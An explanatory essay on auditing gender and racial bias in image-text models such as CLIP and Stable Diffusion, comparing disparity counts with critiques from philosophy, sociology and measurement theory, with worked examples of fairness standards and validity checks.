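# Combining social theory with computational audits of bias in image-text models

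## Image-text models, bias audits and the social sciences that study them

An image-text model is a computer system that connects pictures and words. Some label photographs, some match images with captions, and text-to-image models generate pictures from written prompts. In a bias audit, researchers give a model chosen inputs and compare its outputs across social groups, usually by gender, race or age. The result is typically a disparity, which is a measured difference between groups. For example, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, had Stable Diffusion XL, a free generator from 2023, produce more than a thousand pictures for the prompt "a doctor". Their software labelled 90.7% of them male, compared with 5.4% of the pictures for "a nurse".

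Researchers disagree about whether numbers like these are enough to show that something is wrong with a model. Those who think more is needed turn to social theory, which is philosophers' and social scientists' accounts of how societies work. They differ over whether it adds an interpretation of what the images mean or an explanation of how the disparity arose and who had the power to produce it.

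### How the models work

Much of this research involves CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the models on 400 million images collected from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, drawn mainly from English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. They used the text people had already put on the web instead of having the images labelled for the purpose.

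CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. To calculate it, one multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. For example, if the lists had only three numbers, a photograph of a doctor might have the embedding (2, 1, 2), the words "a doctor" (1, 2, 2), and the words "a beach" (−2, 2, 1). Each arrow has length 3, so the photograph and "a doctor" score (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or about 0.89, close to the maximum of 1. The photograph and "a beach" score (−4 + 2 + 2) / 9, which is 0.

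During training, CLIP takes 32,768 image-caption pairs at a time and computes the similarity of every image with every caption, which produces about a billion scores. The training procedure then adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the true pairs and lower all the others. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the only signal is which text came with which image. Training therefore doesn't take into account whether a caption is accurate or kind.

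To label a photograph with CLIP, a user writes a list of categories, and the model returns the one whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. The user can choose any categories, and CLIP will always return one of them.

OpenAI never released its collection, but LAION-400M, a public one of similar size, gives an idea of what captioned web images contain. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label nearly 200 million human figures in it. The software classed 42% as men and 35% as women, and could not classify the rest as either.

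A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion XL first uses a text encoder, often CLIP's, to turn the prompt into numbers. It then starts with random noise and removes it little by little, with the encoded prompt guiding every step, until a picture remains. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the network learns to do this by predicting the noise that developers have added to captioned pictures, given the noisy picture and its caption. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), many leading systems have since moved to flow matching, a related technique that needs fewer steps, and use a large language model to interpret the prompt.

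The starting noise is random, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and an auditor can conclude very little from a single image. A prompt also leaves most of the picture unspecified. "A doctor" specifies no sex, age or skin colour, but a photographic portrait has to have all of them, so the model fills them in from patterns in its training data and any adjustments its developers made later. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with prompts as bare as "a person" or "someone". Across 3,200 pictures, more than 96% of the people looked white. Gemini's pictures skewed towards women and GPT Image's towards men.

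### What a bias audit does

An auditor chooses inputs, collects outputs, assigns a group label to each output and compares the groups. Hartley and Fisher (2025) followed these steps in *Seeing Is Believing?*, a small British study of how image generators depict doctors. They gave two free generators the prompt "Face of a" followed by the name of each of 30 medical specialties, and collected 1,200 images. Each researcher separately sorted every image into male, female or not classifiable, and the two then discussed their disagreements. They dropped 25 images in which, for instance, a surgical mask hid the face, and compared the rest with recruitment to specialist training in England between 2021 and 2023. Men made up 82% of the images and 47% of the recruits, and neither generator produced any female general practitioners, orthopaedic surgeons or urologists.

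Each of these choices can change the result, including the wording of the prompt. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) asked six freely available models for pictures of hospital staff. FLUX.1-dev drew men in 67% of its pictures for "a corporate portrait of a surgeon" but in 5% for "a beautiful portrait of a surgeon". Qwen-Image drew only male surgeons however the researchers phrased the request. A percentage for "surgeons" therefore applies only to a particular model and prompt wording.

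The gender labels are also a problem because a generated face belongs to nobody and has no gender apart from how it looks. Ding and colleagues obtained the 90.7% for "a doctor" by having CLIP compare each picture with four descriptions of a man, such as "a male face", and four of a woman, and recording whichever set scored higher on average. A picture that scored 0.25 for man and 0.24 for woman would count as male, just like one with a wide margin. CLIP's own biases may also affect the labels, which would make the audit circular. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), an early audit at OpenAI, found that CLIP attached the label "doctor" more often to men than to women in photographs of members of the US Congress. If CLIP associates white coats with men, it may label an ambiguous figure in a white coat as male.

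That probably does not explain much of the 90.7%. Vandewiele and colleagues sorted their 15,000 images by eye and found no androgynous figures. They also found that Stable Diffusion XL depicted 93% of cardiologists and 97% of surgeons as men.

An audit's result also depends on the population the auditor picks for comparison. *Generative AI in Medicine* reports that one set of generated pictures had significantly too few women in 6 of 19 specialties when compared with practising physicians, and in 12 when compared with doctors in training, a larger share of whom are women.

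### Disparity, bias, unfairness and harm

Audits often use "disparity" and "bias" interchangeably, but the words mean different things. A disparity is only a measured difference, such as 90.7% against 9.3%. Calling it a bias means that the outputs depart systematically from a reference point, which someone has to choose. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (Gandhi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of the ophthalmologists in generated images were men, compared with 71 to 73% of those practising in North America. The images therefore overrepresented men relative to an even split but slightly underrepresented them relative to the profession. The researchers concluded that whether such images count as biased depends on their intended use.

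Calling a generator's pictures unfair is a moral judgement that they wrong someone, and how far they depart from the real figures does not settle it. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* reports that women make up 27.3% of specialists in adult critical care, 78.3% of those drawn by DALL-E 3 and 9.3% of those drawn by Midjourney. DALL-E 3 missed the real figure by 51 percentage points and Midjourney by 18. Someone may still judge Midjourney's pictures more unfair because of something the percentages don't measure, such as the long history of keeping women out of medicine.

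Representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed or left out, as opposed to the loss of a job, loan or service. In the OpenAI audit, Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP 10,000 photographs of faces and a list of categories that included "animal", "gorilla" and "chimpanzee" alongside the human ones. CLIP put 14.4% of the pictures of Black people into one of the non-human categories, and no more than 7.6% of those of any other group. The disparity is part of the harm, but equal rates would not have removed the harm, because each such label is an insult in itself.

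Even a set of pictures with as many women as men could sexualise the women. Hartley and Fisher noticed that the women among their generated doctors tended to have make-up, jewellery and prominent lips, especially in dermatology and plastic surgery, and they worry that such pictures help to excuse the sexualising of women at work. This was an impression, and they did not count how often these features appeared.

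Harmful portrayals can also lead to harm in decisions such as hiring. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated hiring exercise with 570 American adults. Participants who had seen generated faces that other people had rated as very attractive later judged real candidates less trustworthy and less hireable, and advanced fewer of them to interview. Seeing retouched photographs did not have this effect.

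### Social structure and power

Two terms from social theory recur in this literature. The first, social structure, is a pattern of relations between groups that distributes resources, standing and power, and that persists as individuals come and go. In a hospital, for example, heads of department direct specialists, who direct trainees and technicians, and people's sex and race have long affected which of these posts they reach.

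Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, looked for such a pattern in 4,400 pictures from four generators, covering ten jobs in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care. They report that men predominated most among heads of department, but their figures only partly support this. Averaged over the four generators, men make up between 73% and 78.5% of the three kinds of department head and 42.5% of anaesthesia technicians, which looks like a hierarchy. But they also make up 79.5% of intensive care fellows, who are doctors still in training. Results also differed between generators, with men making up 98% of DALL-E 3's heads of anaesthesia and 44% of Midjourney's. Age followed rank more closely, with the few people over sixty appearing mainly as leaders.

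Power here means the capacity to shape what other people can do and how others see them, whether or not they agree to it. It need not involve giving orders. A person who writes a list of categories has some of this power. Agarwal and colleagues tested CLIP with two lists, and the young people in the photographs had no say in either. With the original list, CLIP put 29.5% of the photographs of people aged 10 to 19 into a crime-related or non-human category. When the researchers added the word "child" to the list, the share fell to 14.7%.

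### Four disciplines and one set of pictures

Consider again the thousand or so pictures that Stable Diffusion XL returned for "a doctor".

A philosopher would ask what could make a set of generated pictures of doctors wrong. None of the pictures shows an existing doctor, so none is false in the way a photograph with the wrong name under it is. Perhaps the set as a whole implies something about doctors, but then one has to say what it should match. Gandhi and colleagues name two candidates: the profession as it is, and a more equal picture of it that may shape who feels welcome there. They observe that the two can conflict. Choosing between them requires an argument about what pictures are for and who can be wronged by them.

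Sociologists study how groups relate to one another and how inequalities between them last. They would ask which social arrangement outside the model the pictures of doctors belong to, and whether the pictures help to sustain it. Alvero and colleagues take this approach to attractiveness, treating it as a judgement based on social standards rather than a property of a face. They scored faces from 27 generators with three automated measures, each built on a different set of ratings or labels. The highest-ranked group differed between measures, but faces from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people took the bottom three places on all of them. A sociologist would be most interested in the shared bottom ranking because it resembles the ranking by skin tone that researchers have documented among human judges.

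Science and technology studies examines how people make knowledge and machines, and the social consequences of the choices they make along the way. A researcher in this field would ask how the prompt came to return these pictures and not others. In *Situating the social issues of image generation models*, Katirai, Garcia and colleagues (2023) divide the life of a generator into acquiring data, designing the model, deploying it and using the images, and point out that generated images can return to the web and become training data. Some decisive steps, such as filtering the data, are easy to miss. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) recounts that the makers of the LAION collections used OpenAI's original CLIP to filter their image-caption pairs. A model trained on one company's unpublished data therefore helped determine which pictures later models would learn from.

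An ethnographer spends long periods observing and talking with a group of people to learn how they understand what they do. In this case, the ethnographer would start with the pictures and then look for the people involved with them, such as the engineer who chose the training data, the lecturer who needed an illustration quickly and took the first one offered, and the students who saw it. Hartley and Fisher suggest showing generated images of doctors to medical students and discussing what they see, though they did not do so themselves. Counting male faces cannot show whether a student takes a slide full of male surgeons as a warning about her own prospects or does not notice it.

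## The arguments that disparity figures are not enough

Critics of bias audits make at least four complaints about disparity figures: the categories and baselines already contain social judgements, a disparity doesn't show why it is wrong or for whom, audits leave out the setting in which people use a model, and audits direct attention to disadvantaged groups instead of the people who make the decisions. Most of these arguments come from research on hiring, courts and text-processing software, so they may not all apply to image-text models.

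### Categories and baselines

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, question what researchers mean when they measure the effect of someone's sex. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but within departments the gap disappeared, because women more often applied to departments with fewer places per applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a diagram with one arrow straight from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. On his account, the straight arrow, or direct effect, represents intentional discrimination. One measures it by comparing men and women who applied to the same department.

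The calculation assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one could change without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is false of sex because it confuses causes with constituents. A thrown rock causes a window to break, whereas hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule. It makes little sense to ask what effect being Catholic has apart from Sunday Mass, the Pope and the resurrection, because these make Catholicism the religion it is. In the same way, they argue, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, so a researcher who holds choice of department fixed removes part of what she set out to measure.

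They defend this view with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, because a childhood bully had them, behaves irrationally and perhaps unkindly. But this isn't the special wrong that people call discrimination, since earlobes make no difference to how society treats anyone. That would change if schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. Sex discrimination is therefore distinctively wrong because of the wider social pattern, which Pearl's diagram separates from sex and treats as an effect of sex.

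This argument does not affect the finding that 90.7% of the doctors generated by Stable Diffusion XL looked male, because a head count makes no causal claim. It does affect two further steps that auditors often take, which are holding other things equal and choosing a baseline. To test whether CLIP does not label a member of Congress a "doctor" because she is a woman, an auditor might edit her photograph so that she looks like a man. The auditor then has to decide whether to change her hair, make-up and clothes as well as her face, and so has to decide what looking like a woman consists of. Choosing a baseline also involves a judgement. Comparing generated surgeons with practising ones treats the profession's current mix of men and women as neutral, although whatever keeps women out of surgery may be part of the problem.

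In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) reply that researchers can accept all this and still measure causes. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and because it is red, and both explanations are true at different levels of detail. An "alignment" translates the detailed description into the coarse one, for example by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The coarse description is a sound abstraction if changing crimson to cyan and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing red to blue. They propose that race is a coarse description of many finer features and relations, so changing it always changes some of them, just as changing an object from red to blue always changes its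 shade.

An auditor can check whether this condition holds by changing one feature of a face at a time. If CLIP's use of "doctor" falls by about 10 percentage points whether the auditor gives the face longer hair, make-up or a softer jaw, then "looking like a woman" is a usable summary of the three changes. If the label's use falls by 30 points for make-up and not at all for the jaw, the average of 15 doesn't match either change, and the auditor has no single effect of gender to report.

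Mossé and colleagues concede that someone has to choose the alignment, partly on moral grounds. The two sides therefore agree that the category contains a social judgement, but disagree about whether this rules out causal measurement. Mossé and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a researcher can write the judgement down and others can replace it to see whether the result holds. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept formal models, but they want researchers to draw diagrams of what constitutes a social group before debating how to treat it fairly.

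Donna Haraway, a theorist of science, argued more generally in 1988 that what people know depends on their social and political position, an idea she called "situated knowledge". In *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, an audit of Google's reverse image search, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021) apply this idea to themselves, reflecting on how being a white man and a Black woman affects their reading of the results. Some counts are still better than others. Anyone who runs the same software on the same pictures of doctors will get 90.7%, whatever their background. Their position matters when they decide that the software should have two categories, male and female, and when they decide what the figure means.

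### Why a disparity is wrong, and for whom

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in software that processes written language to examine how researchers explain what is wrong with the biases they study. They searched the main archive of computational linguistics for "bias" or "fairness" in papers available before May 2020, dropped those that used the words in other senses, and followed citations to and from the rest. They sorted each paper twice, by the harm that motivated it and by the harm that its technique measured or reduced. Many papers fell into more than one category, so the category counts add up to more than 146.

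| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers whose technique addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of jobs, credit and the like | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with language typical of a group | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The largest mismatch is in the first row. Thirty papers cited harms such as lost jobs or credit as motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Some papers warned that stereotypes in one piece of software would carry over into CV screening, but did not test this. Blodgett and colleagues also found no apparent moral motive in 32% of the papers, which often treated bias simply as a source of errors.

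Even the same phrase could refer to different problems. Researchers used "racial bias" to describe both software that placed African American names close to unpleasant words and software that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first kind of software could harm the people being written about, while the second could harm the people writing.

The papers on stereotyping were better grounded. One well-known technique adapts a psychological test that measures how quickly people associate groups with good or bad words. Other papers look for the "double bind", in which people find women who succeed at typically male tasks less likeable than equally successful men.

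The survey covers only text, but its question applies equally to generated pictures of doctors. Besides discouraging students, such pictures might lead patients to mistake female doctors for nurses. Evidence of this effect would have to come from patients, and the pictures of nurses would matter as much as those of doctors.

Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers draw on existing work about language and social hierarchy, state which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, and engage with the people affected. An auditor could follow all of this advice and still use disparity figures. The survey therefore documents a common failure in how researchers use numbers, but does not settle how much they could learn from a measurement they had justified in this way.

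### The setting of use

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness is a property of social arrangements such as courts and workplaces, of which software is only one part. Computer scientists learn to describe a system only by its inputs and outputs. This habit, known as abstraction, makes software reusable, but Selbst and colleagues think it leads fairness researchers into five traps.

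In the framing trap, researchers examine too small a part of the system. Courts in the United States use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing. Its makers may guarantee that racial disparities stay below some limit, but a judge makes the decision, and the guarantee may fail if she follows the software only in some cases. Image generators can have a similar problem. Suppose a generator draws male and female surgeons equally often, so an audit of it would find perfect parity. It offers four pictures at a time, and a lecturer picks a man whenever there is one. All four pictures will show women only one time in 16 (½ × ½ × ½ × ½), so about 94% of the lecturer's slides will show men.

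The portability trap is to assume that what works in one place will work in another. Selbst and colleagues recount how French light bulbs and generators failed in West Africa, where the designers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. For the same reason, a publisher in Nigeria can't judge whether pictures of doctors suit a textbook there from an audit that compares them with medical recruits in England.

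The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, and a definition based only on outcomes can't distinguish the two. Mathematics also can't determine which of two conflicting definitions to use, such as an even split between men and women or a split that matches a mostly male profession.

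The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change their behaviour when a new technology arrives. When two similar hospitals acquired CT scanners, an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians extended to who would run the machines and interpret the scans. The solutionism trap is to assume that the best remedy must be technical. For example, a lecturer who needs a picture of a surgeon could ask a colleague to pose for one.

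Courts and employers use software for a known purpose, but an image generator has no single setting. The same picture of a surgeon can end up in a lecture, an advertisement or a joke. This strengthens the complaint, because parity in the generator may not carry over to any of these uses, but it also means that no auditor can follow every use. As a manageable compromise, Selbst and colleagues suggest including at least one social element, such as an institution or something a person might do. The lecturer's habit is one such element, and the 94% figure shows that researchers can sometimes count what happens in the setting too.

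In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further, though he writes only about software that makes decisions about people. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, yet he knows of no independent audit of whether such products work. One tool that assesses video interviews gave the same recording a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. A tool that doesn't work could pass a bias audit by working equally badly for everyone. Employers also use such tools mainly for poorly paid jobs in shops and call centres, and an audit of a single tool can't detect this inequality between occupations.

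Narayanan still sees some value in disparity figures. He credits public scrutiny of bias with a few real improvements, such as Amazon scrapping a CV screener that disadvantaged women. He regards fairness measures as possible warning signs of problems in the whole decision process, but objects to treating them as targets.

### Studying up

In 1972, the anthropologist Laura Nader called on her colleagues, who had largely neglected elites, to "study up" by researching powerful people and institutions. *Studying up* (Barabas et al., 2020) applies her idea to research on algorithmic fairness, using the example of software that estimates defendants' risk before trial. Barabas and colleagues reframed their questions to focus on those who hold authority in the American court system, rather than only on how the software treats defendants.

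Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya argue that studying powerful people produces knowledge about a neglected part of the social hierarchy, puts inequalities of power at the centre of research, and gives researchers something new to investigate. They tried this by having Google's search label photographs of people at the top of the technology industry.

*Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) argues that the word "bias" obscures questions of power. It opens with the example of Facebook's rule that users must go by their real names. In 2015 Facebook's software failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as real, and the company cancelled their accounts. If the problem is bias, the remedy is to train the software on more Indigenous names. Miceli and colleagues accept that the software was biased, but they would also ask who decides what a real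 name is and whether Facebook needs the rule at all.

They make a similar point about the workers who label training data. These workers, who often have low pay and little job security, follow categories that managers and clients set. Many researchers treat the workers' personal opinions as a source of bias and devise ways to detect and correct them, but this will not add a third gender to a client's list that has only two.

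Studying up changes whom researchers study but not necessarily their methods, since they can count judges' decisions as easily as defendants' outcomes. Access is the greater difficulty. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya would ideally have investigated how Google's designers and owners shaped its search, but the company's secrecy made that infeasible, so they studied the algorithm instead and learned about the people behind it only indirectly.

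Figures about disadvantaged groups can also influence powerful institutions. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes an audit in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis software performed worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and further research and advocacy led some governments to restrict facial recognition. Miceli and colleagues would ask whether better recognition of dark-skinned faces is an improvement if the police use it for surveillance. Nobody could settle that question from the audit's error rates, but they helped make it a public issue.

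### What theory and computation can each contribute

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya claim four benefits for combining social theory with computation. Theory helps researchers understand an algorithm and the inferences it makes. By placing the algorithm in its social context, researchers also learn about society, including how it positions different groups and which power structures persist. The combination shows how algorithms and society affect each other, for example when people learn to see themselves the way software classifies them. Finally, computation provides a great deal of structured evidence to support a qualitative interpretation.

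This last benefit is the easiest to accept, since no one could interpret tens of thousands of search results by reading them one at a time. The claim to learn about society risks being circular. A researcher who uses a theory of society to interpret a model's labels, and then cites those labels as evidence for the theory, learns nothing new about society without other evidence. Finding out how people come to see themselves requires research with those people, which an audit of outputs doesn't include.

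Abebe and colleagues ask what computing can offer people who want deep social change, and describe four roles. As a diagnostic, computing measures a problem precisely, as the face-analysis audit did, but the measure can become a target. Under an American guideline, it is strong evidence of discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. Some employers now strictly meet that threshold but neglect other kinds of bias.

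As a formalizer, computing forces people to state exactly what they want. For example, a government might be able to subsidise only one of two families. The subsidy would cut the first family's risk of financial ruin from 90% to 80%, and the second's from 50% to 10%. The money should go to the second family if the aim is to have as few ruined families as possible, but to the first if the aim is to protect the family in most danger. A promise to help families in need leaves this choice open, but a computer program can't allocate the subsidy until someone has made it. However, formalizing also favours whatever is easy to quantify.

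Computing can also serve as a rebuttal by showing that a technical plan won't work. When the US immigration authorities wanted an algorithm to predict which visa applicants would contribute to society, a group of computing experts replied that no method could make that prediction reliably, and the authorities later dropped the plan. The danger is that officials conclude they only need a better algorithm.

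The last role is synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* drew attention to poverty by describing the software that administers welfare, but readers may come away blaming the software for the poverty. Image audits can be misread in the same way. Pictures of male surgeons can draw attention to inequality in medicine, or they can make that inequality look like a fault in an image generator.

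### A hundred engineers

Suppose a generator produces 100 pictures of engineers, 50 of men and 50 of women. A count by gender would show parity, even if 80% of the men were holding tools and only 20% of the women were.

The head count clearly missed something, but another statistic revealed it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) addresses a similar problem by purely statistical means. A lender's model might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, approving men and women at the same rate while treating them differently. Ferrara's method calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict a person's group from these contributions. If the predictions are better than chance, the lender's model treats the groups differently.

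One can apply the same idea to the engineers by guessing "man" for everyone with a tool and "woman" for everyone without one. This rule is right for 40 men and 40 women, or 80% of the pictures, compared with 50% by chance.

Before an audit can report a disparity in who is shown holding tools, someone has to decide to count tools. A program could compare every kind of object in the pictures instead, but if it compared 200 kinds at the usual 5% significance level, about ten would appear to differ even if the generator treated men and women identically. Statistical corrections can address this, but they can't identify which of the real differences matter. A gap in who holds tools seems more important than a gap in the colour of hard hats because of what people take tools to mean, which is already a small piece of social theory.

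The theory also affects what the count means. If holding a tool suggests skill, the pictures make the women look less skilled. If viewers associate tools with manual work and empty hands with management, the same pictures make the women look senior to the men. A researcher could investigate this by asking viewers who seems to be in charge, which would produce more numbers. The example therefore shows only that the first measure was inadequate. Choosing and interpreting a better one requires theory, and whether the portrayal wrongs anyone remains a moral question.

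### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as democracy or ideology. Robert Adcock and David Collier described a general procedure for this in 2001, and *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to generative AI. The procedure starts from a background concept, the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the term to things they can observe. They then build an instrument, such as instructions for annotators and a rule for adding up their answers, and use it on a sample of outputs to obtain scores.

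Their main example is text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then draw on earlier research to list patterns that make a text demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. A text's score is the number of times these patterns occur. They decide who should count the patterns only after defining the score. Sociolinguists know the patterns best, members of the groups have relevant experience, and crowdworkers cost the least.

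Auditors should define a construct before measuring it, because changing the definition can change the disparity. Suppose an audit measures how competent 50 men and 50 women look in pictures of engineers, and first gives one point for holding a tool. The men average 0.8 and the women 0.2. An engineer then objects that directing other people's work also shows competence, and 30 of the women and 5 of the men are doing this. If each sign of competence earns one point, the men average 0.9 and the women 0.8. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1 without any labels being corrected.

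Keeping the definition of competence separate from the scoring software lets engineers join the argument about the definition without understanding how the software works, which Wallach and colleagues regard as a major advantage. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to let communities define what makes a picture of their own cultural objects appropriate.

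Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often skip defining the concept they want to measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, defined a stereotype only broadly, so their crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

A measure is valid to the extent that it captures what researchers intend it to. Researchers can't establish this by checking accuracy against a set of correct labels, because abstract constructs have no labels that everyone accepts. Wallach and colleagues therefore use seven kinds of evidence, which Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach had discussed in earlier work. The first two, face validity and content validity, concern the definition and how faithfully the instrument follows it. A measure has face validity if it looks reasonable. It has content validity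 if it covers the important parts of the construct and nothing else. The objection about directing other people's work is a challenge to content validity.

Four more concern how the scores relate to other evidence:

- Convergent validity requires agreement with established measures of the same or a similar construct, such as viewers' ratings of each engineer's competence.
- Discriminant validity requires the scores to differ from measures of other constructs. If they closely track how muscular the engineers look, they may be measuring that.
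- Hypothesis validity means that the scores confirm something already known about the construct. If people are known to see chief engineers as more competent than trainees, pictures of chief engineers should score higher.
- Predictive validity means that the scores predict something outside the pictures, such as which engineer viewers would ask for advice.

Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring. If developers know that auditors count the tools in pictures of women, they may train the generator to show every woman holding one. The score would improve, but the pictures might still be condescending.

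The procedure's convergent test needs another measure that researchers have already validated, and a new construct may not have one. Wallach and colleagues also admit that no definite point makes a measure valid enough, although they expect stronger evidence when more is at stake. Their procedure largely answers the complaints about hidden judgements and unexplained harms. It also takes the setting into account, because they want researchers to retest validity in every new context. It does less to address power, because even if more people help define the construct, whoever commissions the audit can still decide which constructs to measure and whether to act on the scores.

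### Objections to using social theory

A sceptic may say that social theory can explain any result. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya take Pierre Bourdieu's account of cultural reproduction, in which people pass on the values of the society that formed them, and apply it to an algorithm. If Google's labels had flattered women, someone could have said that the company wanted to look progressive.

The objection is fair when researchers choose their interpretation after seeing the results. They can avoid it by stating in advance which result would count against that interpretation. For example, someone who expects an image generator to reproduce a hospital's hierarchy can predict that the share of men will rise with rank. The pictures that Beldagli and colleagues collected only partly supported this prediction. Other uses of theory, such as the proposal to ask who decides what a real name is, make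 no predictions. They can be worthwhile if the questions are productive, but data cannot confirm them.

The choice of theory may also seem arbitrary. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya chose Bourdieu's because it suited their study and because they wanted to show that audits can benefit from theories that weren't developed for technology. Neither reason shows that his theory explains the labels better than a simpler account, such as that the search repeats the words that most often accompany similar pictures on the web.

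Defenders of theory can reply that auditors who avoid it still have to choose categories and a baseline, and usually give fewer reasons for their choices. This supports using some theory, but not any particular one. To choose between theories, researchers need a case in which they predict different things. The count of 40 men and 10 women fits both the idea that tools suggest skill and the idea that they suggest low rank, but the two ideas lead to different predictions about whom viewers will take to be in charge.

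Developers can act on some of the critiques. They can define a construct before scoring it, as Wallach and colleagues advise, or test a generator together with the people who choose among its pictures. Miceli and colleagues want dataset documentation to describe the social conditions in which people produced the data, which could include labellers' instructions. Other criticisms are meant for someone else. A developer can do little with the argument that police should not use facial recognition however accurate it is, but several American cities have banned police from using it.

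Some critics go further and argue that small technical improvements do harm because they delay deeper reform. Narayanan shares their doubts about technical fixes but points out that this claim is hard to test. He finds it unclear whether efforts to make software fairer have worsened injustices or merely failed to reduce them.

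## Audits that count and compare

Quantitative audits can address questions that nobody can answer by looking closely at a few pictures: how large a disparity is, whether it has shrunk since the last version of a model, and how much of it comes from the training data. These audits rely on only a few measures. The simplest is the share of each group in a set of generated images.

### Group shares in generated images

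In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four successive versions of Stable Diffusion in this way. They chose 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female, and worded the request for each in five ways. Each model produced 100 images per occupation, 20 for each wording, for a total of 8,000. DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, labelled 76.4% of the images male. Even for the historically female occupations, it labelled 57.6% male.

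If a generator drew men half the time, the share of men in 95% of 100-image samples would fall within 9.8 percentage points of 50% (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.098). Sixteen of the 80 combinations of occupation and model fell inside that range, so Gupta and Brown treat them as uncertain. With 2,000 images per model, the margin of error is only about 2 points. The drop from 81.0% male in Stable Diffusion XL to 70.1% in its successor, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, is therefore much too large to be chance.

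This margin covers only random variation in the starting noise and does not account for the choice of wordings. The share of men varied most between wordings in the newest model, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points, compared with 9.6 in the oldest.

### Three standards of fairness

An auditor needs a standard to call 76.4% too high. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) describe three in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, their survey of research from 2022 to 2025. Demographic parity requires groups to appear equally often. Proportional representation requires them to appear as often as they do in some real population, such as a country's workforce. Equal performance requires the model to work equally well for every group.

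Suppose women are 30% of the people who do a job but appear in only 20% of the images generated for it. The generator is 30 points away from demographic parity (50% women) and 10 points away from proportional representation (30% women). If the developer adjusts it so that 45% of the images show women, it becomes much fairer by the first standard, with a gap of 5 points, but less fair by the second, with a gap of 15.

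Gupta and Brown's results contain a real example of this. On average, the share of men was 28.9 points away from an even split in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, and 29.1 points away in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest, so there was no progress by demographic parity. But women's share fell short of their share of the American workforce by 27.1 points in the oldest model and 20.4 in the newest. The newest model came closer to the labour statistics because it showed mostly women in seven of the ten historically female jobs, whereas the earlier ones did so in two to four. The title *Newer Is Not Fairer* is therefore accurate if fairness means an even split, but not if it means matching the workforce.

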